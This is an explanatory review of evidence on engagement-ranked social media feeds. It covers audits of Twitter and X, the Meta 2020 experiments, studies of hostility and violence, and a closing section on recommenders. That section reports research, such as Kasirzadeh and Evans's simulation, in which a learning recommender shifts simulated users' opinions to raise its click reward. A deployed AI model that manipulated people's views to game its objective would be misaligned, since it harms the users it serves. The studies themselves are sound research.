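| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
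| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.24 standard deviations means the typical tweet in the ranked feed is more hostile than about 59% of tweets in the chronological feed. An increase of 0.75 means the typical political tweet is angrier than about 77% of them. So the ranker made hostility moderately more common and anger in political tweets much more common. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the results were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers.

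A very weak link between hostility and engagement could produce these results. If the ranker picked its ten tweets from 1,000 candidates that resembled the chronological ones, the chosen tweets would score about 2.7 standard deviations above average. A correlation of 0.09 between score and hostility would then make them 0.24 standard deviations more hostile than average.

Twitter's ranking algorithm made readers feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but wanted the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Time spent was therefore a poor proxy for what these users said they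 wanted from political content, and a somewhat better one for other content.

The researchers also tried sorting about 20 tweets for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The ten highest-rated tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the ten Twitter had chosen. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after reading the engagement-ranked tweets. People who ask for a calmer feed may partly be asking for one without their opponents. The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this effect, because Twitter had picked about half of them for engagement, and that half may have included few civil posts from opponents.

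The participants were crowd workers willing to install an extension, and they were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They also had to read every tweet, whereas most people scroll past many of them. They rated how they felt just after reading, so the ratings don't show whether ranking changes attitudes for longer. But the ratings are good evidence that Twitter's ranker in 2023 selected angrier and more hostile political content than users would have seen just from the accounts they chose to follow.

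### Users' values and the values a feed promotes

A person's answer about one tweet may reflect a passing mood. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead compared feeds with people's basic values. The researchers recruited 715 X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. An extension collected each person's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed.

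The study used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, caring and personal security. Participants stated how much each value mattered to them, and a language model trained on human ratings identified the values that posts expressed. The researchers then estimated whether expressing a value made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, an effect they call *amplification*.

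The table shows the average Spearman correlation between users' own values and the values in each kind of content. This correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the feed amplifies values in the same order as how strongly the user holds them, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

| Content compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
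| Posts the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts users believed it amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranker tended to pick posts from those accounts that did not match those values. The correlation between how much users cared about each value and how much the ranker amplified it was weakly negative, at −0.15 overall. For any two values, there was roughly a 55% chance that the ranker favoured the one the user cared about less, against 50% if the rankings were unrelated. Users also thought the feed matched their values better than it did. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04. The evidence is therefore stronger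 for a difference between the parties than for a mismatch among all users.

The ranker amplified posts that expressed rule-following, tradition and the security of society, and it demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for all people. The study shows a gap between what people value and what the feed promotes, but it is less direct evidence about conflict than the Twitter audit, because a post can express any of these values with or without hostility.

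Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the gap. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched users' values, while Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that did not. If the ranker weights replies heavily, a Democrat who argues with a post will see more posts like it and argue with those too. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern, and they made up most of the engagement.

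The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. Replies were 6.8% of recorded reactions, so the researchers' 961 labelled reactions, from 149 people, would include only about 65 replies. The weight of 27 they cite also comes from the 2023 code, which may have been out of date by autumn 2024.

The researchers also did not change anyone's feed, so other causes could produce the same pattern. If Democrats care less about tradition and security, a ranker that promoted those values to everyone would match Republicans' values better, even if it learned nothing from Democrats' replies. Posts with values closer to Republicans' also drew most of the engagement across X. Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might come from the amount of right-wing content on X or from partisans differing in how readily they react, and that he did not want to speculate further. The paper calls for causal tests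 of the proposed loop.

### Facebook's change and the people who wrote for it

These audits compare existing posts. The best-known evidence of how ranking affects what people write comes from Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change. The company said it wanted to favour conversation among friends and family over passive viewing, and it weighted a significant comment as heavily as 30 likes, close to the ratio Twitter later published.

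Publishers soon saw which of their articles spread widely. Later in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain, according to documents that Hagey and Horwitz reported. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew about 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from readers who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's pieces on subjects such as animals and self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content or accept smaller audiences.

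Peretti's example is harder to dismiss than the complaints of publishers who had lost traffic, because he was complaining about an article that had done well. But it is only one article, which he chose to make his point, and a list on that subject might have started the same argument under the old formula.

Political parties in several European countries described the same pressure to Facebook's researchers. Besides the Polish party that reported a turn to negative posts, Spanish parties said they attacked opponents harshly because they had learned that this brought the most engagement. Positive posts and posts about policy reached fewer people than before. Some of the parties that had become more negative also worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

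These reports are somewhat credible because it is awkward for a party to admit that it has become nastier. But blaming an algorithm for the decision is also convenient. The parties could not check what they would have posted without the change, and election campaigns or new rivals could have pushed them in the same direction.

Facebook's spokesman argued that partisan divisions are older than the company. Lars Backstrom, then a vice president of engineering, offered a narrower defence. He told the reporters that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such cases. This defence covers spammers and people who post false stories for money. But a lawful party that attacks its rivals more often because attacks reach more voters breaks no rule, so a team that looks for abuse would have no reason to stop it.

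### Why adaptation is a separate effect

Ranking existing posts changes which of them people see. When authors adapt to the ranking, the supply of posts also changes. The two effects can add up, and comparing feeds at a single moment will miss most of the change in supply.

Suppose half of a party's posts are negative, and ranking gives each negative post twice as many views as a positive one. Negative posts then make up 67% of views, compared with 50% in a chronological feed. If the party notices and raises its share of negative posts to 80%, as the Polish party said it had, they make up 89% of views with ranking and 80% in a chronological feed.

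An auditor who compares the ranked and chronological feeds before the party adapts finds a difference of 17 percentage points in the negative share of views. After the party adapts, the difference is only nine points because the chronological feed has become more negative too. By then, the negative share of views has risen by 39 points since before ranking began, and a user who switches ranking off avoids only nine of those points.

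Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their audit. They add that ranking also affects whom people follow, since users tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them. Over time, this makes a chronological feed more like the ranked one. Their estimates may therefore understate ranking's effect on Twitter by 2023, though the audit can't measure by how much.

Authors can adapt to a ranking formula without knowing it. A party's staff can see that attacks get more views and write more of them, so the party ends up optimizing for reach as a proxy for votes. Other authors don't change how they write, but those who already write angrily gain followers, while milder ones lose their audience and post less. Publishing the code helps authors adapt faster. Mick reads each release of X's code with the help of an AI model and tells posters what has changed, including that a post that fishes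 for replies may now lose its reply points. One reason X gave for keeping its predictors of rule-breaking private, according to Kumari, was to stop bad actors from using them to get around its rules.

The same process can reward better writing. If a formula gave more reach to posts that people share because they agree with them or find them useful, parties would have a reason to write more of those. Parties adapt by producing more of whatever the formula favours, so its weights affect both what they write and which posts people see.

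Ordinary platform experiments are badly suited to measuring how authors adapt to ranking. If a company switches ranking off for 1% of its users, authors still write for the other 99% and have almost no reason to change. To detect adaptation, a platform would have to change the ranking for most of an author's audience, for example in one country or one language, and compare what authors write there with what they write elsewhere. The reports from BuzzFeed and the European parties make it likely that Facebook's formula changed what some professionals wrote, but they include no such comparison, so they can't show how large the change was across the whole platform.

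## Does engagement ranking change political attitudes, hostility or violence?

In 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm showed users angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed would have. To test whether reading such posts for weeks makes people dislike their political opponents more, researchers have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users and compared their survey answers with those of other users. In these experiments, affective polarization either did not change detectably or moved by a few degrees on a 100-point feeling thermometer. Nobody can run such an experiment on violence, so the evidence on violence comes from investigations, court cases and statistical comparisons between places.

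### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Users agreed to take part, and the researchers altered the feeds of a random subset for about three months. The table shows what three of these changes did on Facebook, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

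| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Uncivil content fell by almost half; content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news; untrustworthy news fell by more than half | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages | Like-minded content fell by about a third | None detected |

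Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran the chronological experiment on both platforms. They had predicted it would lower issue and affective polarization. Users spent much less time on the platforms and liked, reshared and commented less, but neither kind of polarization was significantly lower after three months. Turnout and news knowledge did not change significantly either.

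The chronological feed removed much of the incivility but added material from untrustworthy sources. If both affect how people feel about the other party, the two changes could have cancelled each other out. Some users also switched to other ranked feeds. Iyer reports that people in the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become polarized by hearing mostly from their own side. Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed, and none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. The replacement posts came mostly from sources that leaned neither way, so people did not hear much more from the other side. Even without this change, only about a fifth of Facebook users got more than three-quarters of their content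 from like-minded sources.

Another experiment in the same project paid some people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election, and the effects on both kinds of polarization were close to zero. If leaving the platform does so little in six weeks, reordering posts is unlikely to do much more. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also found no detectable effect on polarization when researchers removed political ads for six weeks from the feeds of random subsets of 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users. But a 2018 experiment found less political polarization among people who had left Facebook, so the result may depend on the year and on what else people are reading.

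### The dispute over emergency measures

In early November 2020, while the experiments were running, Facebook began making dozens of emergency changes to its ranker to limit false and inflammatory content around the election. Bagchi and colleagues pointed this out in a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed study, and estimated that the changes cut users' views of untrustworthy news by about a quarter. For part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were therefore comparing the chronological group with users whose ranked feed was unusually restrictive.

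The emergency measures matter most for the claim that ranking protects people from misinformation. Suppose an ordinary ranked feed has 100 untrustworthy posts and the emergency version has 75. A chronological feed with two-thirds more than the emergency version has 125. So even if the emergency measures had applied throughout, the chronological feed would still have had 25% more untrustworthy posts than the ordinary ranked feed, rather than 67% more.

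The letter is weaker evidence about polarization, on which it has no data. If the measures also removed posts that make people angry at the other party, the comparison would understate the effect of Facebook's usual ranking. This is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, because the measures covered only part of the three months and the other experiments also found no effect.

Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

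### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Participants in the Meta experiment had already been using ranked feeds, so the study could show the effect of removing a ranker but not of first introducing one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning the ranked feed on and turning it off, without X's involvement.

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, about 1,200 had started on the chronological feed and about 3,760 on the ranked feed. About half of each group switched to the other feed. The table compares those who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Changes are in standard deviations, and none of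 the results in the right-hand column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
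| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical user to about the 55th percentile of the group that stayed on the chronological feed. In the raw answers, 41% of those who switched the algorithm on viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33% of those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly twice it. The switch-off group was three times as large, and the study would almost certainly have detected a leftward shift of 0.12 there.

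### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's ranked feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Once a user follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the ranked feed off doesn't remove them.

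To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed. These contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had used the chronological feed throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed.

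The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in attitudes. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. These people had also chosen an unusual setting, and they were slightly older than other participants, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the sample to correct for such differences did not change the results, but the study couldn't measure whether people who prefer to control their own feed may also react differently to a ranked one.

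The same mechanism could explain why removing the ranker on Facebook had no effect, because users there had spent years adding friends, groups and pages, partly from what the ranker showed them. But this is an inference from another platform, and testing it would require Facebook users who had never had a ranked feed.

### A shift in opinion without more hostility

An engagement objective contains nothing about conservative policies, so the rightward shift may be a side effect. The data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted the most engaging political posts, which at that time and place happened to be conservative, and that a different country's feed could lean the other way. Posts in the ranked feed averaged nearly five times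 as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which fits his account.

The other possibility is that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted this result. The experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Both facts make it more likely that the result was a by-product, but outsiders can't rule out a deliberate change to the code in 2023.

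Either way, opinions on policy changed, but feelings about the parties did not. Views on a war or a criminal case are probably easier to change in seven weeks than a decades-old party loyalty. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected. If so, issue polarization between the two sides rose slightly, though the sample was too small to test differences between the groups reliably.

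### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching a whole feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed only the position or number of hostile political posts. Science published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

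The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's X feed before it appeared. A language model scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For one group, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For another, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had a control group whose feeds were left unchanged.

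The study ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 US users, all Democrats or Republicans. It began with three days of normal use, followed by seven days of re-ranking and a survey the next day.

| Result compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
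| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the next-day effects to about three years of the rise in American affective polarization. This helps convey their size, but a change measured a day later may fade within a week, while the national trend has lasted for decades. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey. The next-day effects on warmth are also uncertain, with intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the first group and −4.8 to −0.2 for the second.

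Adding 23% had as large an effect as removing 91%, which is odd if each hostile post has the same effect. The extension inserted only posts that agreed with the reader's politics but moved down posts from either side, and the two kinds may affect readers differently. The intervals are also wide enough that the similar results could be due to chance. Participants' suspicions about the extension are a less likely explanation, since 74% said they had noticed no effect from it. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that users basically couldn't notice the re-ranking.

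This experiment shows that hostile posts can make people feel colder towards the other party, but not that engagement ranking puts those posts in the feed. In the researchers' own data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On that evidence, a ranker that follows engagement would increase hostility mainly by showing more political posts. Milli and colleagues' audit suggests a stronger effect, because the political tweets Twitter selected were themselves angrier.

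*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests the link to engagement more directly. In a controlled experiment, a ranking that both rewarded engagement and personalized results increased audience polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme items. The experiment measured what people chose to consume, not how they felt about opponents, and results from a small artificial ranking may not apply to a real platform.

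### A longer test in 2024 and 2025

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a preprint by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), is the closest thing to a replication of the Piccardi experiment. The researchers assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers, which promoted or added constructive posts, or news from reliable sources. The altered feeds ran for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

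Across the five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The estimate for each ranker was negative, though only two were significant on their own. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly.

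The 2.1 degrees in the Piccardi experiment measures only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5-degree narrowing in Stray and colleagues' newer study came from people liking their own party less. Stray and colleagues still describe the two figures as similar. Both studies found effects in the same direction, but too small for an ordinary survey of a few hundred people to detect.

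This study, too, shows what happens when designers change a feed to reduce hostility. It doesn't by itself show that engagement ranking had raised hostility, because the new rankers may have reduced hostility that the platforms' own rankers didn't cause. For example, a news story from a reliable source could make readers less hostile even if the original ranker had been harmless.

### Short and long exposure

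If hostility builds up as people read, six months of a gentler feed should reduce it more than one week does. The six-month study found no larger effect than the one-week study, which counts against rapid accumulation. But its extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still got the platform's usual ranking on their phones. Its rankers also worked differently from the one-week study's ranker, which moved hostile posts down. The comparison also can't show how ten years of ranking affects someone who joined a platform at 15.

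The X experiment suggests that timing matters in another way. If a ranker mainly affects which accounts people follow, most of its effect may appear early and then persist. An experiment on established users would then find little effect, however long it ran, because past ranking has already shaped their networks.

### Average users and vulnerable ones

All these studies report averages, which can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose ranking makes 1% of users 20 degrees colder towards the other party and leaves everyone else unchanged. Average warmth would fall by only 0.2 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues designed their samples to detect effects of 2 degrees or more, so they would almost certainly have missed it. On a platform with 50 million users, 1% is half a million people.

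The Knight First Amendment Institute essay similarly objects to concluding from the 2020 studies that social media is not to blame. Research on radicalization focuses on people who commit extreme acts, for whom online and offline influences usually combine over a long time. But the essay also questions the popular idea that recommenders lead ordinary users step by step to extremism. Studies that found such an effect on YouTube used bots that clicked at random, and real users do not watch more extreme videos on YouTube than they find elsewhere on the web.

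Engagement ranking could still affect a vulnerable minority of users, but finding no average effect is not evidence that it does. To test for such an effect, researchers would have to specify the vulnerable group in advance, for instance people who already approve of political violence, and recruit enough of them to detect it.

### Individual and society-wide effects

An experiment on individuals can also miss effects that reach everyone. Let r be 1 if a person's own feed is ranked and 0 if it is chronological, and let R be the share of all users with ranked feeds. Suppose a person's hostility depends on both:

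hostility = a·r + b·R + everything else

Here a is the effect of reading a ranked feed, and b is the effect of living among people who read and write for ranked feeds. In an experiment on a small sample, R, the share of people with ranked feeds, is close to 1 for both groups, so b affects both equally and the difference between them measures only a. Abolishing ranking for everyone would change hostility by a + b. If a is 0.5 degrees and b is 3 degrees, the experiment would find an effect of 0.5 degrees, but abolishing ranking would change hostility by 3.5 degrees.

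The b term includes the effects of parties writing more attacks because attacks spread, and of people being angrier because their friends are. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their own study had this problem, because users with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Stray and colleagues say they could not estimate these wider effects, but expect them to add to the benefit of their rankers.

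That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has measured b. The testimony from BuzzFeed and the European parties makes it likely that b is above zero for the content people see. How much that content affects hostility is unknown, and the effect could even be negative if ranked feeds also spread appeals for calm.

The long-term trend sets some limit on how large a + b can be. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, according to Stray and colleagues. More than half of that period had passed before Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. Something other than feed ranking, such as changes in the parties or in television news, must have caused the earlier part of the rise and may well have caused some of the later part. Ranking could still have kept the trend going when it would otherwise have slowed.

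### Myanmar

Hostility reported in a survey is very different from physical violence. Support for political violence did not change in the 2020 experiment that removed reshared posts, and the 2024 study also found no significant effect on it. But very few people commit political violence, and those who do may not answer surveys honestly or at all.

Myanmar is the case that researchers and lawyers cite most. From August 2017, an army campaign of killing and burning drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not estimate how much violence the posts had caused, and asked that the question be examined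 independently and thoroughly.

Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR and published it in November 2018. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the company agreed with BSR's conclusion that people had used the platform to foment division and incite offline violence. The essay adds that the same military groups restricted Facebook in 2021 to prevent opposition to their coup. This suggests they thought the platform was useful to their opponents too.

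These findings leave little doubt that Facebook mattered in Myanmar, but they are much weaker evidence about the role of ranking. Soldiers ran popular pages and fake accounts to spread hatred, and they could have done so with a chronological feed. In September 2017, chain messages on Facebook's Messenger warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other group would attack. People forward such messages to one another, and no feed ranker chooses them. The company also had very few moderators who could read Burmese, which would have been a failure under any ranking.

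In 2022, Amnesty International used leaked company documents and interviews with refugees to argue that Meta's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content. The argument is plausible, because Facebook already ranked posts by predicted engagement in 2017, and hateful posts can draw a lot of engagement. But nobody has published a comparison of what people in Myanmar saw that year with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Facebook adopted the "meaningful social interactions" formula in January 2018, so it can't have contributed to the violence of August 2017.

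### Hate crimes in Germany, Russia and the United States

Economists have tried to measure the effect of social media on violence by comparing places. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017 in a paper published in 2021. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland week by week, and asked whether attacks rose more in towns where more people used social media. In simplified form, their model is

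attacks in town i in week t = β × (use in i × posts in t) + town effect + week effect

The town effect removes lasting differences between towns, such as a strong local far-right scene. The week effect removes anything that affects the whole country at once, such as news of a terrorist attack. β then shows whether weeks with many anti-refugee posts are more violent in towns with heavy social media use than in towns with light use, and Müller and Schwarz found that they were. The link disappeared in weeks when a local internet failure or a Facebook outage cut people off. That is hard to explain if social media only reflected anger that would have led to violence anyway.

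Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019) studied how the Russian network VKontakte affected ethnic hate crime. Fellow students of its founder, Pavel Durov, at St Petersburg State University were among the first users and brought the network to their home cities. Those cities therefore adopted it earlier for a reason unrelated to ethnic tension, which allowed the researchers to estimate its effect. Greater use led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that the network helped violent people find one another.

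In another paper, Müller and Schwarz found that anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States rose more in counties with more Twitter users after Trump's presidential campaign began in 2015. To separate Twitter's effect from other differences between counties, they used the home counties of people who joined Twitter around the time of a 2007 festival where it first became popular.

All three studies support the claim that social media can increase violence where hatred already exists, but none isolates the effect of ranking. An outage removes the ranker along with the page, the comments, the private groups and the messages. A city with more VKontakte users has more use of all the network's features. In the American case, Trump's campaign began in June 2015, before Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. A study of ranking would need places that had the same platform at the same time but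 received the ranker on different dates, for example because a company introduced it one language at a time.

The hate-crime studies are compatible with the null results from surveys, because a few dozen extra attackers in a country of 80 million people would not change the average reading on a feeling thermometer. The Russian result also fits the idea that effects concentrate among people and places already prone to hostility, although the cause there may be easier coordination rather than a change in anyone's feelings.

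### The lawsuit over Ethiopia

During the war that began in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2020, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of supporting the rebels. Some gave details of where he lived. His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he reported the posts to Facebook repeatedly and that the company did not act in time. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home in November 2021.

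In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, the researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, sued Meta in Nairobi, where contractors moderated content for the region. They asked for a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion, more moderators, and changes to stop the algorithm from promoting incitement. Meta said that its rules forbid incitement and that it had invested heavily in enforcing them. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no power to hear the case. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that they did, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the killing.

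The claim combines two accusations that need different evidence. The plaintiffs can use the dates of the son's reports and the company's replies to show that Meta failed to remove the posts. To show that ranking helped cause the killing, they would have to establish how the posts reached the people who acted on them. If those people already followed the pages that published the posts, a chronological feed might have shown them the same material. The case against ranking is much stronger if they would not have seen the posts without it. Meta's delivery records, if the company kept them, could help show which happened.

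## Can a learning system change people's opinions to raise its own score?

Recommenders rewarded only for clicks have learned to push simulated users towards opinions that made them click more. Nobody has shown that a deployed system does this to real people. Whether a system learns to do this depends largely on how far ahead it optimizes, because changing someone's opinion usually reduces clicks at first and increases them only later.

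### How the horizon creates an incentive

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items in sequence. A moderate item earns an average of 0.5 clicks each time. A polarizing item earns 0.4, but it changes the user so that a partisan item shown afterwards earns 0.8. A system that counts only the next click picks the moderate item, but one that maximizes total clicks across both steps polarizes the user, because the polarizing and partisan items together earn 1.2 clicks, while two moderate items earn 1.0.

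If the system discounts the second step by γ, polarizing pays when

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which is true when γ is above one third. If the user keeps reading and partisan items go on earning 0.8, the threshold falls to one quarter, since the system loses 0.1 clicks once and gains 0.3 at every later step.

A long horizon also makes small effects worth pursuing. Suppose partisan items earn only 0.55 clicks each from a polarized user. Over two items, polarizing the user earns 0.95 clicks, which is less than the moderate choice earns. Over ten items, polarizing earns 5.35 clicks, compared with 5.0 for the moderate choice.

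A learning system doesn't need any concept of politics to change users' opinions, only enough data to estimate that clicks rise after it shows certain items. Changing opinions is a means to getting more clicks, while any quarrels a user then has at home are a side effect that the system's objective doesn't measure. If moderate people clicked more, the same system would learn to make users more moderate.

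### A recommender that learned to polarize

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to change users' opinions to raise its own score. The recommender offered a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users were a strong and a moderate partisan on each side, and a centrist. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other.

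Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a polarizing rule into the simulation. Whenever a partisan saw an article from the opposing side, the rule multiplied their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averaged more than one, with the chance capped at 75%. They based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more partisan, though they describe it as greatly simplified.

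The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and corrects the estimates as results come in. It had a record of how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked, but no direct information about opinions. With the discount factor γ at 0.999, a click at the end of the session counted almost as much as the next click.

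In the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist user, to whom the polarizing rule didn't apply, got mostly centrist articles. The recommender followed the same pattern with more extreme partisans it had not been trained on.

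Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a learning system changes people's opinions to raise its own score. By their test, a recommendation is tampering if the system would not have learned to make it in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. Showing right-wing articles to someone known to be left-wing meets that test, because it raises the system's score only if it shifts their preferences and so increases later clicks.

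A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the learner kept settling on tampering even though other policies earned similar rewards. But the simple recommender also polarized users by accident, since ten random picks include about three from the opposing side. If each of those raised the strong-left user's click rate by a fifth, three would raise it from 40% to 69%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender that left opinions alone could have earned as much.

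### Whether a short horizon prevents it

Setting γ to 0 removes the reason to give up a click now for more clicks later, but opinions can still shift. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1. How much the user likes an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. After each item, the user's preferences p move towards an item q that they like, or away from one they dislike:

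p ← p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

Here η sets how easily preferences move. If the recommender keeps showing one item that the user mildly likes, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1 and a starting angle of 60 degrees, liking rises from 0.50 to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. The system's score rises and the user's taste narrows, even though the system does no planning. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge would have the opposite effect.

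A system can also pursue long-term gains when its designers meant it to be short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note that a recommender can become more accurate either by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. They call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. A change in how engineers train the system can reveal the incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it.

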